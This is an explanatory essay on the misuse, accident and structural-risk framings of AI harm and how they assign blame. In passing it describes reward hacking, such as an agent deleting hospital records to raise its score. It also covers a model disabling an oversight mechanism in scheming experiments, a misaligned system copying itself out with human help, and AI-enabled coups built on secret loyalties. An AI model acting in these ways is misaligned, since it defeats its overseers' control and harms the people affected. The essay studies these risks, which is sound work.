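# Misuse, Accident and Structural Risk: How Framings of AI Risk Assign Responsibility and Direct Research

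## What do "misuse", "accident" and "structural risk" mean?

Misuse, accident and structural risk are three categories that researchers, companies and governments use for the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In an accident, the system causes harm that nobody intended. Structural risk comes from the incentives and competition under which many people and organisations build and use AI systems. An event can often fit more than one category, and the choice of category affects whom people blame and what they try to fix.

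Suppose that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, wipes a hospital's patient records. In one version, a dismissed administrator whose password still works orders the deletion. In a second, nobody wants to lose any records, but a clerk asks the agent to delete duplicates and it mistakes the live database for an old copy. The third version involves the same mistake but begins two years earlier, when every hospital in the region had a person confirm each bulk deletion. One hospital dropped the check to save money, its rivals did the same to keep up, and by the day of the mistake no hospital thought it could compete if it alone kept the check.

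Several organisations were involved between the agent's creation and the loss of the records. The developer is the organisation that trained and released the underlying AI model. The deployer built that model into a product or service, in this case perhaps record-keeping software for hospitals. A developer that sells its own chatbot is also its deployer. Downstream use is whatever deployers and users do with a model after its release. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access, that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers and deployers can both add them, which is one reason a user's bad intent does not settle who should have prevented a harm.

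Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. An accident is harm from an AI system that nobody intended, though some authors reserve the word for the much smaller class of harms that nobody could have foreseen. Misalignment, which older writing treats as a kind of accident, means that an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Structural risk comes from incentives and interaction among several actors, and changing any one actor would not remove it. It is one kind of system-level risk, which covers any risk that depends on how people, organisations and machines interact, including the failures of tightly connected systems.

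### Where the distinction came from

The modern idea of an AI accident comes from machine learning research. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. They sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. Sometimes the designer specifies the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision. In other cases the objective is right but the designer cannot check it often, as when the robot must tell a stray sweet wrapper from a phone without asking the owner each time. Accidents can also arise from the learning process, as when the robot experiments with putting a wet mop in an electrical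 socket, or brings habits that were safe in an office to a factory floor, where they may be dangerous.

Nearly all of these failures result from someone's choice of objective, training method or data. Calling them "accidents" in this sense did not imply that nobody was at fault. Amodei and colleagues included the word "unexpected" in their broadest description of an accident, but a result that surprises its designer may be one that a more careful designer would have foreseen. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) repeats this description, compares three of the original problems with real deployments, and looks for difficulties that such frameworks do not adequately address.

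Amodei and colleagues supported work on security, privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but treated accidents as a separate class and left those topics off their 2016 list of problems. Two years later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) surveyed deliberate harm in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which reported the results of an Oxford workshop and the research that followed it. Their definition of malicious use, which they acknowledged was loose, covered all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". Their examples included automated hacking, voice impersonation, armed consumer drones, mass surveillance and targeted disinformation. They explicitly distinguished accidents, the unintended harm that AI safety research dealt with, from their own subject, which was intentional use for ends that are harmful from the victim's point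 of view.

That definition does not depend on what the developer wants. A state that trains its own system to track dissidents engages in malicious use as Brundage and colleagues understood it, even though nobody has defied the developer. They also asked AI researchers to help prevent misuse by letting the possibility of it influence what they work on, and by contacting the relevant people when harmful applications are foreseeable.

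They also stated that their scope excluded indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and threats that arise between actors with no malicious aim, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety among competing groups or a conflict that escalates because autonomous weapons act too fast. They called these threats real, important and urgent. The people who helped to distinguish misuse from accident could therefore see that some risks fit neither category.

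One of them, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, returned to the division between misuse and accidents in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe called it "a prevailing approach in the field" and proposed a structural perspective to complement it, arguing that the two categories tend to direct attention to the last step before a harm. They used the two older terms loosely. Misuse covered any unethical use of AI, with malice as the clearest case, and an accident was harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Dafoe later co-wrote Google DeepMind's account of the categories, and Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had worked on both the 2016 and the 2018 papers. The people who drew the distinction overlapped with those who made this early criticism of it, which may explain why the critics added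 to the distinction instead of replacing it.

### How researchers define the terms now

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its version in April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, were concerned with severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant systems that match very skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They named four areas of risk and gave each a driver:

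- **Misuse:** the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The driver is that the user is an adversary.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The driver is that the AI is an adversary.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm through a short run of outputs without knowing that it will do so. The driver is the complexity of the real world.
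- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. Incentives and culture are among the drivers.

Shah and colleagues designed this scheme to group together harms that similar countermeasures might prevent. A company defends itself differently against a hostile customer than against a hostile program, so they asked which actor, if any, has bad intent, and gave less weight to whether the damage falls on a bank, a power grid or a hospital. That is a sensible way to divide the work for an engineer who must decide what to build next, but the scheme was not meant for deciding who should pay for the damage.

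Under this definition, a system "knows" that its output is harmful if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, so that one could in principle predict the harm from them, even if the system cannot put the reason into words. A lending program that rejects applicants from minority groups because of a bias inside the model is therefore misaligned, although few people would think of it as an adversary. A chatbot that makes an ordinary joke about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral has instead made a mistake, because neither the system nor its training contained the fact that made the joke harmful.

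The accidents described in 2016 thus fall into two groups, misalignment and mistakes. Shah and colleagues treat gaming a badly written objective as a source of misalignment, and the robot that disables its own vision is an example. A robot that puts a wet mop in a socket because it has no information about electricity would count as making a mistake. The hospital example becomes a case of misalignment rather than a mistake if the agent deletes live records because emptier disks earn it a better score, and its training contained enough information to show that its developer would object.

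The difference between a mistake and a structural risk is how long it takes to develop. A mistake happens so quickly that the surrounding conditions stay roughly constant. The causes of a structural risk build up slowly enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them, as the hospitals did during the two years they spent giving up their checks.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sorted the risks differently, into three categories, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Misuse, also called malicious use, covers deliberate harm, including fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions occur when AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, from inventing facts and writing faulty code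 to a loss of control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and the report examines two of them, effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

The table places four versions of the hospital story in each scheme.

| What happened | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The administrator ordered the deletion | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
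| The agent confused two databases | Accident | Mistake | Malfunction |
| The agent deleted live records to raise its score | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunction |
| All the hospitals had dropped their checks | Structural risk | Structural risk | Systemic risk |

The labels in the bottom row have related but different meanings. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" to refer to how AI changes behaviour, organisations or society, while "structural" refers to a situation that no single actor can fix alone. Two armies that rush autonomous weapons into service because they fear each other face a structural risk, even if AI has not yet spread through the economy. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might pose a systemic risk under the Act,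 but Bengio and colleagues discuss that danger under malicious use.

The definition of "misalignment" also varies, in a way that affects how responsibility is assigned. Shah and colleagues measure it against the developer's intent. Bengio and colleagues measure it against human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. If a developer trains a companion app to keep lonely people talking for hours, the app is aligned under the first definition because it does what the developer intended, but it can be misaligned with its users under the second. Harm that the developer wanted or accepted is therefore hard to classify under the first definition.

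The term "structural risk" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a level of risk or to a particular harm. Under a one-actor test, a risk is structural if no change in one person, organisation or system would have prevented the harm. Cancelling the administrator's password would have saved the records in the first version of the hospital story, and a clearer label on the live database might have saved them in the second. In the version with the missing checks, a hospital that had kept its own check would also have saved its own records, but it would have borne the cost alone and patients elsewhere would have been no safer. This version therefore passes the test only if one considers the danger across all the hospitals rather than the loss of a single database. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask about the level of risk, whereas Shah and colleagues write of harms that a single change would not have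 prevented, so a reader who uses both can classify the same event in two ways.

Both recent schemes allow an event to have more than one label. Shah and colleagues write that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. They would respond with countermeasures from both areas. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning about their three categories, and their chapter on malicious use includes both criminals who manipulate their victims and companion apps that foster dependence without anyone having planned it. Such overlap does little harm when the categories are used only to organize risks, but it means that a correct finding of misuse is not evidence that the design was sound or that competition played no part.

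People often mix up two disputes about these words. The first is about who is responsible for a harm. When a developer calls a harm misuse, critics suspect this shifts blame from the company that trained the model to the person who used it. Defenders reply that the person who chose to do harm should answer for it. The law has an intermediate concept, foreseeable misuse, which is improper use that a maker could reasonably expect and may have to guard against.

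The other dispute is about attention, namely whether people who look for a culprit or a faulty system overlook the pressures that make such harms likely. People could agree on whom to blame without settling this question, and the reverse is also true. A court could order the developer to compensate the hospital for what the dismissed administrator did without anyone asking why the checks were gone. If a regulator restored the checks at every hospital on the same day, someone could still have to decide who should pay for the lost records.

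## Do misuse and accident divide the cases cleanly?

Both disputes rest on the assumption that misuse can be distinguished from accident. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the computer scientist David Krueger (2023) argued that the most serious cases fit neither description. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, by which Krueger mainly meant human extinction. He posted the argument in January 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, and several of them replied there.

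Krueger expected organisations to release AI systems recklessly, without accounting for the harm to others, because he thought this was the default for any unregulated technology that can cause such harm. If such a release ends in disaster, the word "accident" makes the disaster sound unpredictable and so absolves the people who built and released the system. Yet they should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did. Good intentions don't excuse them, and neither does failing to predict exactly how things went wrong. "Misuse" fits no better, because it suggests that they intended the disaster, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger had in mind more ordinary people, who are selfish enough to accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

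In this argument, "misuse" means ill intent by developers. Under the usual definition, the user intends harm. Harm from a reckless release therefore counts as misuse if a terrorist exploits the system and as an accident if the system fails by itself, and neither label shows that the release was reckless.

Many readers replied that "accident" can mean a result that nobody deliberately chose. Krueger added a note to the post accepting that it can, though he did not think people usually use the word that way. In a second note he explained that he objected mainly to treating "misuse" and "accident" as the only options, and much less to the words themselves. He also allowed that Amodei and colleagues had probably made a useful simplification in 2016, when the point was that misuse is not the only danger.

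His clarification matters because the two categories fail in different ways depending on how "accident" is defined. If an accident is harm that nobody could have foreseen, reckless release fits neither category. Seb Farquhar, one of the researchers who replied, read the post this way and placed negligent but unintended disasters between the two categories. If an accident is any harm that nobody intended, reckless release counts as an accident, but the category then doesn't distinguish reckless developers from careful ones.

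### Can someone be to blame for an accident?

John Wentworth told Krueger that he associated "accident" with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had reduced, which is how he understood industrial accidents to happen. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and "accidentally" drives through the front door of a shop. He added that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down, had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thought it was "structural" that sounded as if nobody was at fault.

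Olivier Coutu agreed with Krueger. He wrote that road-safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" because it deflects blame, as when a child who has broken a vase says he didn't mean to and didn't see it coming. Byrnes replied that a parent who answers "you should have been more careful" accepts that it was an accident and blames the child anyway.

Published definitions differ on whether an accident can be someone's fault. *Analysis of the Characteristics of Fatal Accidents in the Construction Industry* describes an accident as an unintentional bad event caused by error or chance, so someone can still be to blame for it. A Colombian road-safety study, *Loss of years of healthy life due to road incidents of motorcyclists*, reserves the word for chance events that nobody can foresee or avoid, so a fatal crash is not an accident if the driver broke the traffic rules. Some public-health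 writers think the word is harmful. *Injuries are not accidents* suggests that the habit of seeing injuries as accidents may partly explain why prevention gets a low priority, and *The Global Challenge of Child Injury Prevention* attributes a long neglect of preventive measures for children to the same habit, though the neglect may have had other causes too.

Early talk of AI accidents favours the broad sense. *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* finds some evidence that AI safety researchers used the phrase by 2010, but its first clear public use seems to date from 2012. That year, Huw Price quoted the investor Jaan Tallinn as saying that in pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Tallinn was anticipating such an accident, so he cannot have meant an event that nobody could foresee.

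Wentworth and Byrnes are therefore right that "accident" need not excuse anyone. But neither they nor Krueger showed how often listeners hear it as an excuse, and both sides relied on their own sense of the word. Byrnes eventually accepted that some people hear it as Krueger does and said he would clarify his meaning where he could.

### Is the developer's intention enough?

Rob Bensinger defended the dichotomy, saying that the terms might be poor but the concepts were natural. When an AGI does something sufficiently bad, its developers either intended this or did not. He argued that if someone tries to become dictator with an AGI and loses control of it, this counts as an accident, because the developer's wishes don't affect the outcome once the developer cannot carry them out.

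Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant that the developers had to seek the outcome, or whether it was enough that their behaviour would predictably lead to it. Bensinger's distinction leaves this open, so it is unclear whether reckless release counts as misuse or accident. His distinction also suits a world in which the people who build an AGI are the people who use it. When a company sells a model to millions of customers, the developer does not intend a customer's deliberate crime, so Bensinger's distinction would class it as an accident.

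Byrnes himself gave an example that fits neither category. Two countries at war each tell an AGI to help them win, and between them the two systems kill everyone. Each system did roughly what its side asked, so Byrnes would not call the result an accident, and he did not want to call either side a misuser. He concluded that accident versus misuse is "not a good dichotomy for AGI x-risk". He still saw a fairly solid line between an AGI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does what they never wanted. Krueger doubted that line too, because nobody who designed the two systems intended human extinction. He suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications, which leave many outcomes neither wanted nor ruled out.

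Byrnes wanted to keep some such contrast for a practical reason. Newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that a villain will order it to, and in his experience they keep assuming this after many corrections. *Proposal*, a forum post from May 2023, recommended the term "accident risk" for the same reason. It imagines one conversation in which a newcomer keeps asking whether the danger is misuse, and another in which a comparison with car crashes and heavy machinery clears up the confusion at once. Both conversations are invented, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it. One reader liked the idea but could see why some safety researchers might not, because "accident" implies a deviation from a safe default path, whereas with AI the bad outcome is the default. Bensinger complained that the word sounds minor, as if someone had broken a plate.

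The newcomer's mistake is a good reason to say clearly that a catastrophe can happen without anyone wanting it. "Unintentional", which Krueger preferred in most cases, conveys this without suggesting that the catastrophe was unforeseeable. Using the word also doesn't require believing that all harms are either misuse or accidents.

### Words, or paths to catastrophe?

After reading the whole exchange, Byrnes said he still could not tell how much of it concerned connotation and how much concerned the way a catastrophe would happen. As a test, he proposed replacing every "accident" in the writing Krueger disliked with a phrase meaning an incident that the people running the AGI code did not specifically want. If Krueger still objected, the disagreement would be about more than the word "accident".

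Krueger still expected the replacement to cause confusion, because people who write "accident" often reason as if the result were unforeseeable. Beyond this concern about language, he objected that the phrase assumes there is such a thing as "the AGI code" that someone switches on, and so leaves out many ways things could go wrong. He thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change. He worried that people who overlooked this would conclude that developers need only be more careful, even though incentives push developers to be less careful.

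Byrnes's central case was instead an AGI that seeks power and kills everyone. He had drawn a chart of a single team trying to build one AGI without causing a catastrophe that nobody wanted. The team would need a kind of technical manual, and other people would need to follow it. Krueger replied that the chart wrongly separates following the manual from getting rivals to cooperate. He also said that people could agree never to build the dangerous technology, and thought this would be easier than agreeing to build AGI only once it was safe. Byrnes doubted that anyone could put off AGI forever, and if nobody could, someone would eventually need the manual.

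The two disagreements are independent. Someone could find "accident" too forgiving and still expect the catastrophe to come from one badly designed system, or could use the word freely and think competition is the main danger. Settling what the word means would not decide whether money and research should go to the manual or to the agreement.

### The legal scale

Other writers answer such problems with a rival classification. Krueger recommended a scale from law that grades a person's state of mind. He did so in a comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote. The table applies the scale's five steps to the developer of an agent that deletes a hospital's records.

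| Step | State of mind | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Aims at the harm | Wants the hospital to lose its records |
| Oblique intent | Knows that the harm will follow as a side effect | Sells a disk-cleaning agent in the knowledge that it will delete live records |
| Recklessness | Knows that there is a chance of harm | Saw the agent confuse databases in tests and released it anyway |
| Negligence | Should have known that there was a chance | Never tested the agent on anything like a live database |
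| Accident | Had no reasonable way of knowing | Tested with care and met a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed |

In this scale, "accident" has the narrow sense that Krueger gives it. The scale also has a separate category for reckless release for gain, which the dichotomy did not.

The computer scientist Hal Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, uses English and American criminal law to explain the steps from intent to negligence, though the terms vary between countries. His example of oblique intent is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. English juries may infer intention from such certainty if the defendant appreciated it. Similarly, under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, a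 person acts "knowingly" if they are aware that the result is practically certain. The code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A person can be negligent without noticing the risk, because the law compares their conduct with an outside standard.

The steps depend on more than probability. Ashton points out that an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still counts as intending to kill, because otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Below intent, probability matters a lot, and the scale is awkward to apply to a product with millions of users. Ashton notes that a tiny chance of harm can grow large when an automated system repeats an action. Suppose that each conversation with a chatbot carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of serious harm. Over ten million conversations, the chance of at least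 one such harm is above 99.99 per cent. A developer who knows these figures takes a small risk with each user and is practically certain to harm someone. Read literally, the definition of oblique intent would cover this developer, but it would also cover a carmaker who knows that some buyers will die on the road. Most people would first ask whether the benefits justified the risk and whether the maker had taken reasonable precautions. The code's definition of recklessness allows for these questions because it requires the risk to be "unjustifiable", but its definition of knowledge has no such requirement.

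The scale helps with one objection from the original exchange. When Evan Murphy proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness", Bensinger warned that researchers who did not feel reckless would conclude that the risk was low. Negligence answers part of this worry, since a person can be negligent without feeling reckless. It does not answer Bensinger's other worry, that arguments about a developer's psychology can distract from the properties of the AI. A finding of recklessness does not help an engineer work out what to repair.

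Before an Uber self-driving car was in a fatal crash in 2018, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* cites the crash as a case that has structural causes but could also be described well as an accident. Krueger commented that he found it hard to imagine the engineers did not realise they were probably making the car less safe. If he is right, their conduct may have been reckless, though a court would also need to know how large they thought the danger was. The post's author agreed that the crash was not simply an accident and replied that bad outcomes often mix malice, incompetence and incentives. The scale does not account for incentives because it grades each person's state of mind separately.

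### Sixty-four combinations

None of these writers counted the cases, but a made-up example shows how much the two labels leave out or lump together. The harm is the loss of the hospital's records, and the three parties are the user, the developer and the AI system. Each party intended the harm, knew it was likely, should have known, or could not have known. For simplicity, "knew it was likely" combines oblique intent and recklessness. Four possibilities for each of three parties give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations.

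| Condition | User × developer × system | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: the user intended the harm and the developer did not | 1 × 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Accident in the broad sense: nobody intended the harm | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| Neither: the developer intended the harm | 4 × 1 × 4 | 16 |
| Neither: only the system intended the harm | 3 × 3 × 1 | 9 |

Misuse and the broad sense of "accident" together cover 39 combinations and leave out 25. In 16 of these, the developer intended the harm, and Brundage and colleagues would count them as malicious use. In the other 9, only the system intended the harm. These are cases of misalignment, which earlier writers would have counted as accidents.

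In the narrow sense, "accident" covers only the combination in which no party could have known that the harm was likely. "Misuse" and "accident" together then cover 13 combinations and leave 51 uncovered. In 26 of those 51, nobody intended the harm, but at least one party knew that it was likely or should have known.

The broad sense closes that gap, but it does not separate the 18 of its 27 combinations in which the developer knew that the harm was likely, or should have known, from the 9 in which the developer could not have known. The misuse label does not make this distinction either, and the developer knew or should have known in 8 of its 12 combinations.

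The number of combinations doesn't show how likely each one is. A single combination could account for nearly all the harm that AI does, and there may be hardly any developers who want a hospital to lose its records. The totals also depend on how finely one divides the cases. Adding the deployer as a fourth party would raise the number to 256.

### In what sense can a system intend harm?

The nine combinations in which only the system intended the harm are possible only if a system can have intentions. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) argues that we should regard a system as an intentional agent if attributing goals and something like beliefs to it explains its behaviour well. He treats the success of such an explanation as evidence of agency. To the objection that an AI system is only a mechanism, he replies that a brain is one too. Describing a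 person's nerve cells does not make it false that they voted out of conviction, and likewise describing a system's algorithm does not by itself rule out that it has a goal.

List also offers a test of whether a goal produces an action. The goal does so if the agent would not act that way without it, and would act that way with it in other similar circumstances. An engineer could test the agent that deletes live records because emptier disks raise its score by no longer rewarding empty disks and seeing whether the deletions stop. If they did, that would support the claim that the agent aimed at empty disks. It would not show that the agent aimed to harm the hospital, because the loss of the records might be only a side effect, which the agent may or may not have represented.

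Ashton sets a more formal test. An agent directly intends a result if it had other actions available, could observe or infer the result, foresaw by its own estimate that its action could cause the result, and had the result as an aim. Some learning systems fail the third condition because they never explicitly predict the outcomes of their actions. The last condition is easier to meet than it looks, because Ashton lets an observer infer the aim whenever the agent passed over an action that was less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, this means that a speeding driver intends to crash, because he foresees that he might and could have driven more slowly. Ashton defends the rule as reflecting how courts infer aims from conduct, but it nearly removes the distinction his hierarchy draws between intent and recklessness.

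Others doubt that the evidence supports talk of intention at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them. It argues that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, this does not show that the model means them to. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a related complaint about experiments on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers do not want. They compared these experiments with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers read sentences into signs that the animals may have produced almost at random to get food. In one of the AI experiments, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then counted it as scheming when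 it disabled an oversight mechanism. Summerfield and colleagues asked for control conditions and for less language about minds where the evidence does not warrant it, though they did not dismiss the possibility of scheming.

Two further proposals avoid the question of what goes on inside the machine. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, treat intention as a pattern of behaviour. Evaluators could score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features, such as foresight and persistence over time, and average the results. Developers could lower the score by giving a system less memory or fewer tools. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet validated the measure on real systems. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let the law treat a system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes without making the system a legal person.

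The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the view that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. They propose that the law ascribe intentions to a program where a rule requires them, and hold the people who design and use it to objective standards such as reasonable care. In their view, the responsible parties are always human. If we accept this and remove the system from the example, 16 combinations of user and developer remain. Of these, 3 are misuse, 9 are accidents in the broad sense, and 4 are cases in which the developer intended the harm. The developer knew or should have known that the harm was likely in 2 of the 3 misuses and 6 of the 9 accidents, so Krueger's complaint about reckless developers does not depend on whether machines can have intentions.

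## Does calling harm "misuse" excuse the developer?

Krueger's complaint was that the word "accident" absolves developers. Other critics make a similar complaint about "misuse", and about the wider habit of explaining AI harm by what users did. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who call a harm misuse name the user as the wrongdoer.
2. People treat blame as a fixed sum, so any blame they give to the user comes off somebody else's share.
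3. The developer's choices about design, release and safeguards therefore drop out of view.

In the hospital example, the dismissed administrator who orders the deletion plainly does wrong. But suppose the developer knew from its tests that the agent would wipe a database for anyone with a working password, and released it anyway without requiring a second person to confirm. If investigators call the harm "misuse" and look no further, they won't examine the developer's decision.

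### Warnings and disclaimers

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, displays a reminder that the AI is not a real person, and the companion app Replika has a warning that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that such notices shift the burden to users while the companies leave the design unchanged. They cite a study in which AI assistants, which companies design to sound confident, misrepresented news content 45 per cent of the time. They also ask why teenagers can freely use a companion app that is misleading enough to need a warning. They wrote that Replika still had no effective way to check its users' ages.

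Few of these users are misusing anything in the strict sense, which requires intent to harm. A student who believes an invented reference has no such intent. In everyday speech, "misuse" also covers improper use, such as ignoring a warning, so people can easily blame users who made a mistake as if they had meant harm. Someone who uses a chatbot to write blackmail letters is at fault whatever the instructions said, but a user who trusts a wrong answer is at fault only if they had a reasonable way to know better.

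Improper use of a chatbot is also hard to define. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Who's to Blame for AI-Generated Harm* argues that a driver who runs someone over is using the car wrongly, whereas generative AI comes with no manual and no intended purpose. This is slightly overstated, because developers publish policies that prohibit many dangerous uses. But users can't learn from a list of prohibited uses how far to trust a chatbot's answer to a medical question.

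Maitra and colleagues accept that users bear some responsibility, and think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from an AI. A lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes, and clients pay for that care. A notice that an AI companion is not a real person is much less help to a lonely fourteen-year-old. A warning shifts responsibility to users fairly when they can act on it, but less fairly when the company could more easily have fixed the problem itself.

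Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, argue that the harm people suffer from humanlike AI products is an intensified form of the use the company intended, and that it grows as the user becomes more attached. They call this "harm creep". They say the usual talk of "AI safety" instead treats the harm as a malfunction or a user's error, which companies then address with technical adjustments or a notice. If they are right, a companion app can harm someone even if nobody has misused it and nothing in it has broken.

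The first premise is therefore true for deliberate harm but doubtful for much of what the critics complain about. Even where it is true, there may be more than one wrongdoer.

### Is blame a fixed sum?

Blaming the user excuses the developer only if the total amount of blame is fixed, and whether it is fixed depends on what responsibility means. A classification derived from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separates causal, role, moral and liability responsibility, and only liability looks much like a fixed sum.

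The hospital's records would have survived if the administrator had not given the order, or if the agent had asked for a second person's approval. The order and the agent's failure to ask both caused the loss, and discovering one does not make the other less of a cause. Role responsibility, the duties that come with a job, works the same way. The hospital had a duty to cancel the password and the developer had a duty to test the agent, and neither duty reduces the other.

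One party's moral blame does not automatically reduce another's either. A burglar is no less guilty because a caretaker took a bribe to leave the door open. One party's conduct can sometimes reduce another's blame, as when a company misleads a user about what its product does. The user is then less to blame because they knew less, not because the company is also to blame.

Financial liability, unlike blame, is a fixed total to be divided. If restoring the records costs $1 million and the administrator pays $600,000, only $400,000 remains for others to pay. People who often argue over compensation may get used to dividing a total and do the same with blame.

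Legal liability does not have to follow that model fully. In *From Liability Gaps to Liability Overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026) argue that many people have some control over a complex technology, though nobody has complete control. Each of them therefore has some responsibility, whether because they were at fault, could have prevented the harm or benefited from the technology. These responsibilities can overlap and can be partial. For example, a company might have to report a problem without having to solve it. One of their proposals is to presume that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove that they owed no duty of care. They acknowledge that their approach may not close every liability gap and may have chilling effects.

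None of this refutes the critics, because their premise is about how people treat blame, and people may mistakenly treat it as a fixed sum. Maitra and colleagues cite research on climate debates, where stories about personal responsibility and stories about systems often exclude each other because public attention is limited. They expect the same to happen with AI, with calls for individual users to behave better crowding out demands for product recalls, compensation and new laws.

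Attribution theory, which Soh draws on in *Attributing Legal Consequences to and from AI Systems*, suggests how that might happen. It is a psychological theory about whether people explain someone's behaviour by that person's character or by the situation. Calling harm "misuse" encourages the first kind of explanation, since a bad motive is part of the definition. But Soh describes the two perspectives as complementary, and someone who condemns the administrator can still ask about the password.

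A simple experiment would test the second premise directly. Researchers could give two groups the same incident report, with the word "misuse" in one version and a neutral description in the other, and ask what the developer should have done differently. If the group that read "misuse" found less fault with the developer, the critics would have good evidence. Research on climate debates makes that result plausible, but the experiment is still needed.

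### Harm that the developer wants

The definition of misuse causes a separate problem, because it leaves out harm that the developer wants.

Work on AI-enabled seizures of power shows how serious the omission could be. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, including the leaders of an AI company or a government, could use advanced AI to take power. Such a group might command a workforce of AI systems loyal only to its leaders. It might also build secret loyalties into systems that other people use, or keep the most powerful capabilities for itself.

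Suppose the head of an AI company orders its best system to plan a coup, and the system complies. This fits none of the four areas in Shah and colleagues' scheme. It is neither misuse nor misalignment, because the system does what its developer wants. It is not a mistake, because the system knows what the plan is for, and it is not a structural risk, because one person could have prevented it by acting differently. A company's plan for technical safeguards may not be the place to address a chief executive's abuse of power. But a government that used the scheme as its list of dangers would miss the case, and would do better with Brundage and colleagues' broader definition of malicious use.

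The same gap arises with a favoured customer. If a developer removes a model's refusals so that a friendly security service can track down protesters, the service deliberately causes harm without defying the developer. Someone who stole the model and used it the same way would be a misuser, even though the protesters would be equally badly off.

The definition also assumes that a developer has a single intent. A chief executive might plant a secret loyalty that the board and most of the staff would reject. One could call this misuse by an insider if the wishes of the board and staff count as the company's, but not if the chief executive's do.

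Deliberate harm by developers also needs different safeguards, because filters and account bans do little against a person who can switch them off. Protection has to come from other people, such as colleagues who must approve changes to the training or outside auditors who look for hidden loyalties in the model. The simplest way to fix the vocabulary is to keep "misuse" for harm against the developer's wishes and add a separate category for deliberate harm by developers and their chosen customers.

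### What AI engineers think they are responsible for

Most developers do not want anyone to come to harm, but they may not see preventing it as their job. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open-source projects in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but they tended to think that dealing with it was somebody else's job, nearly always outside their own team.

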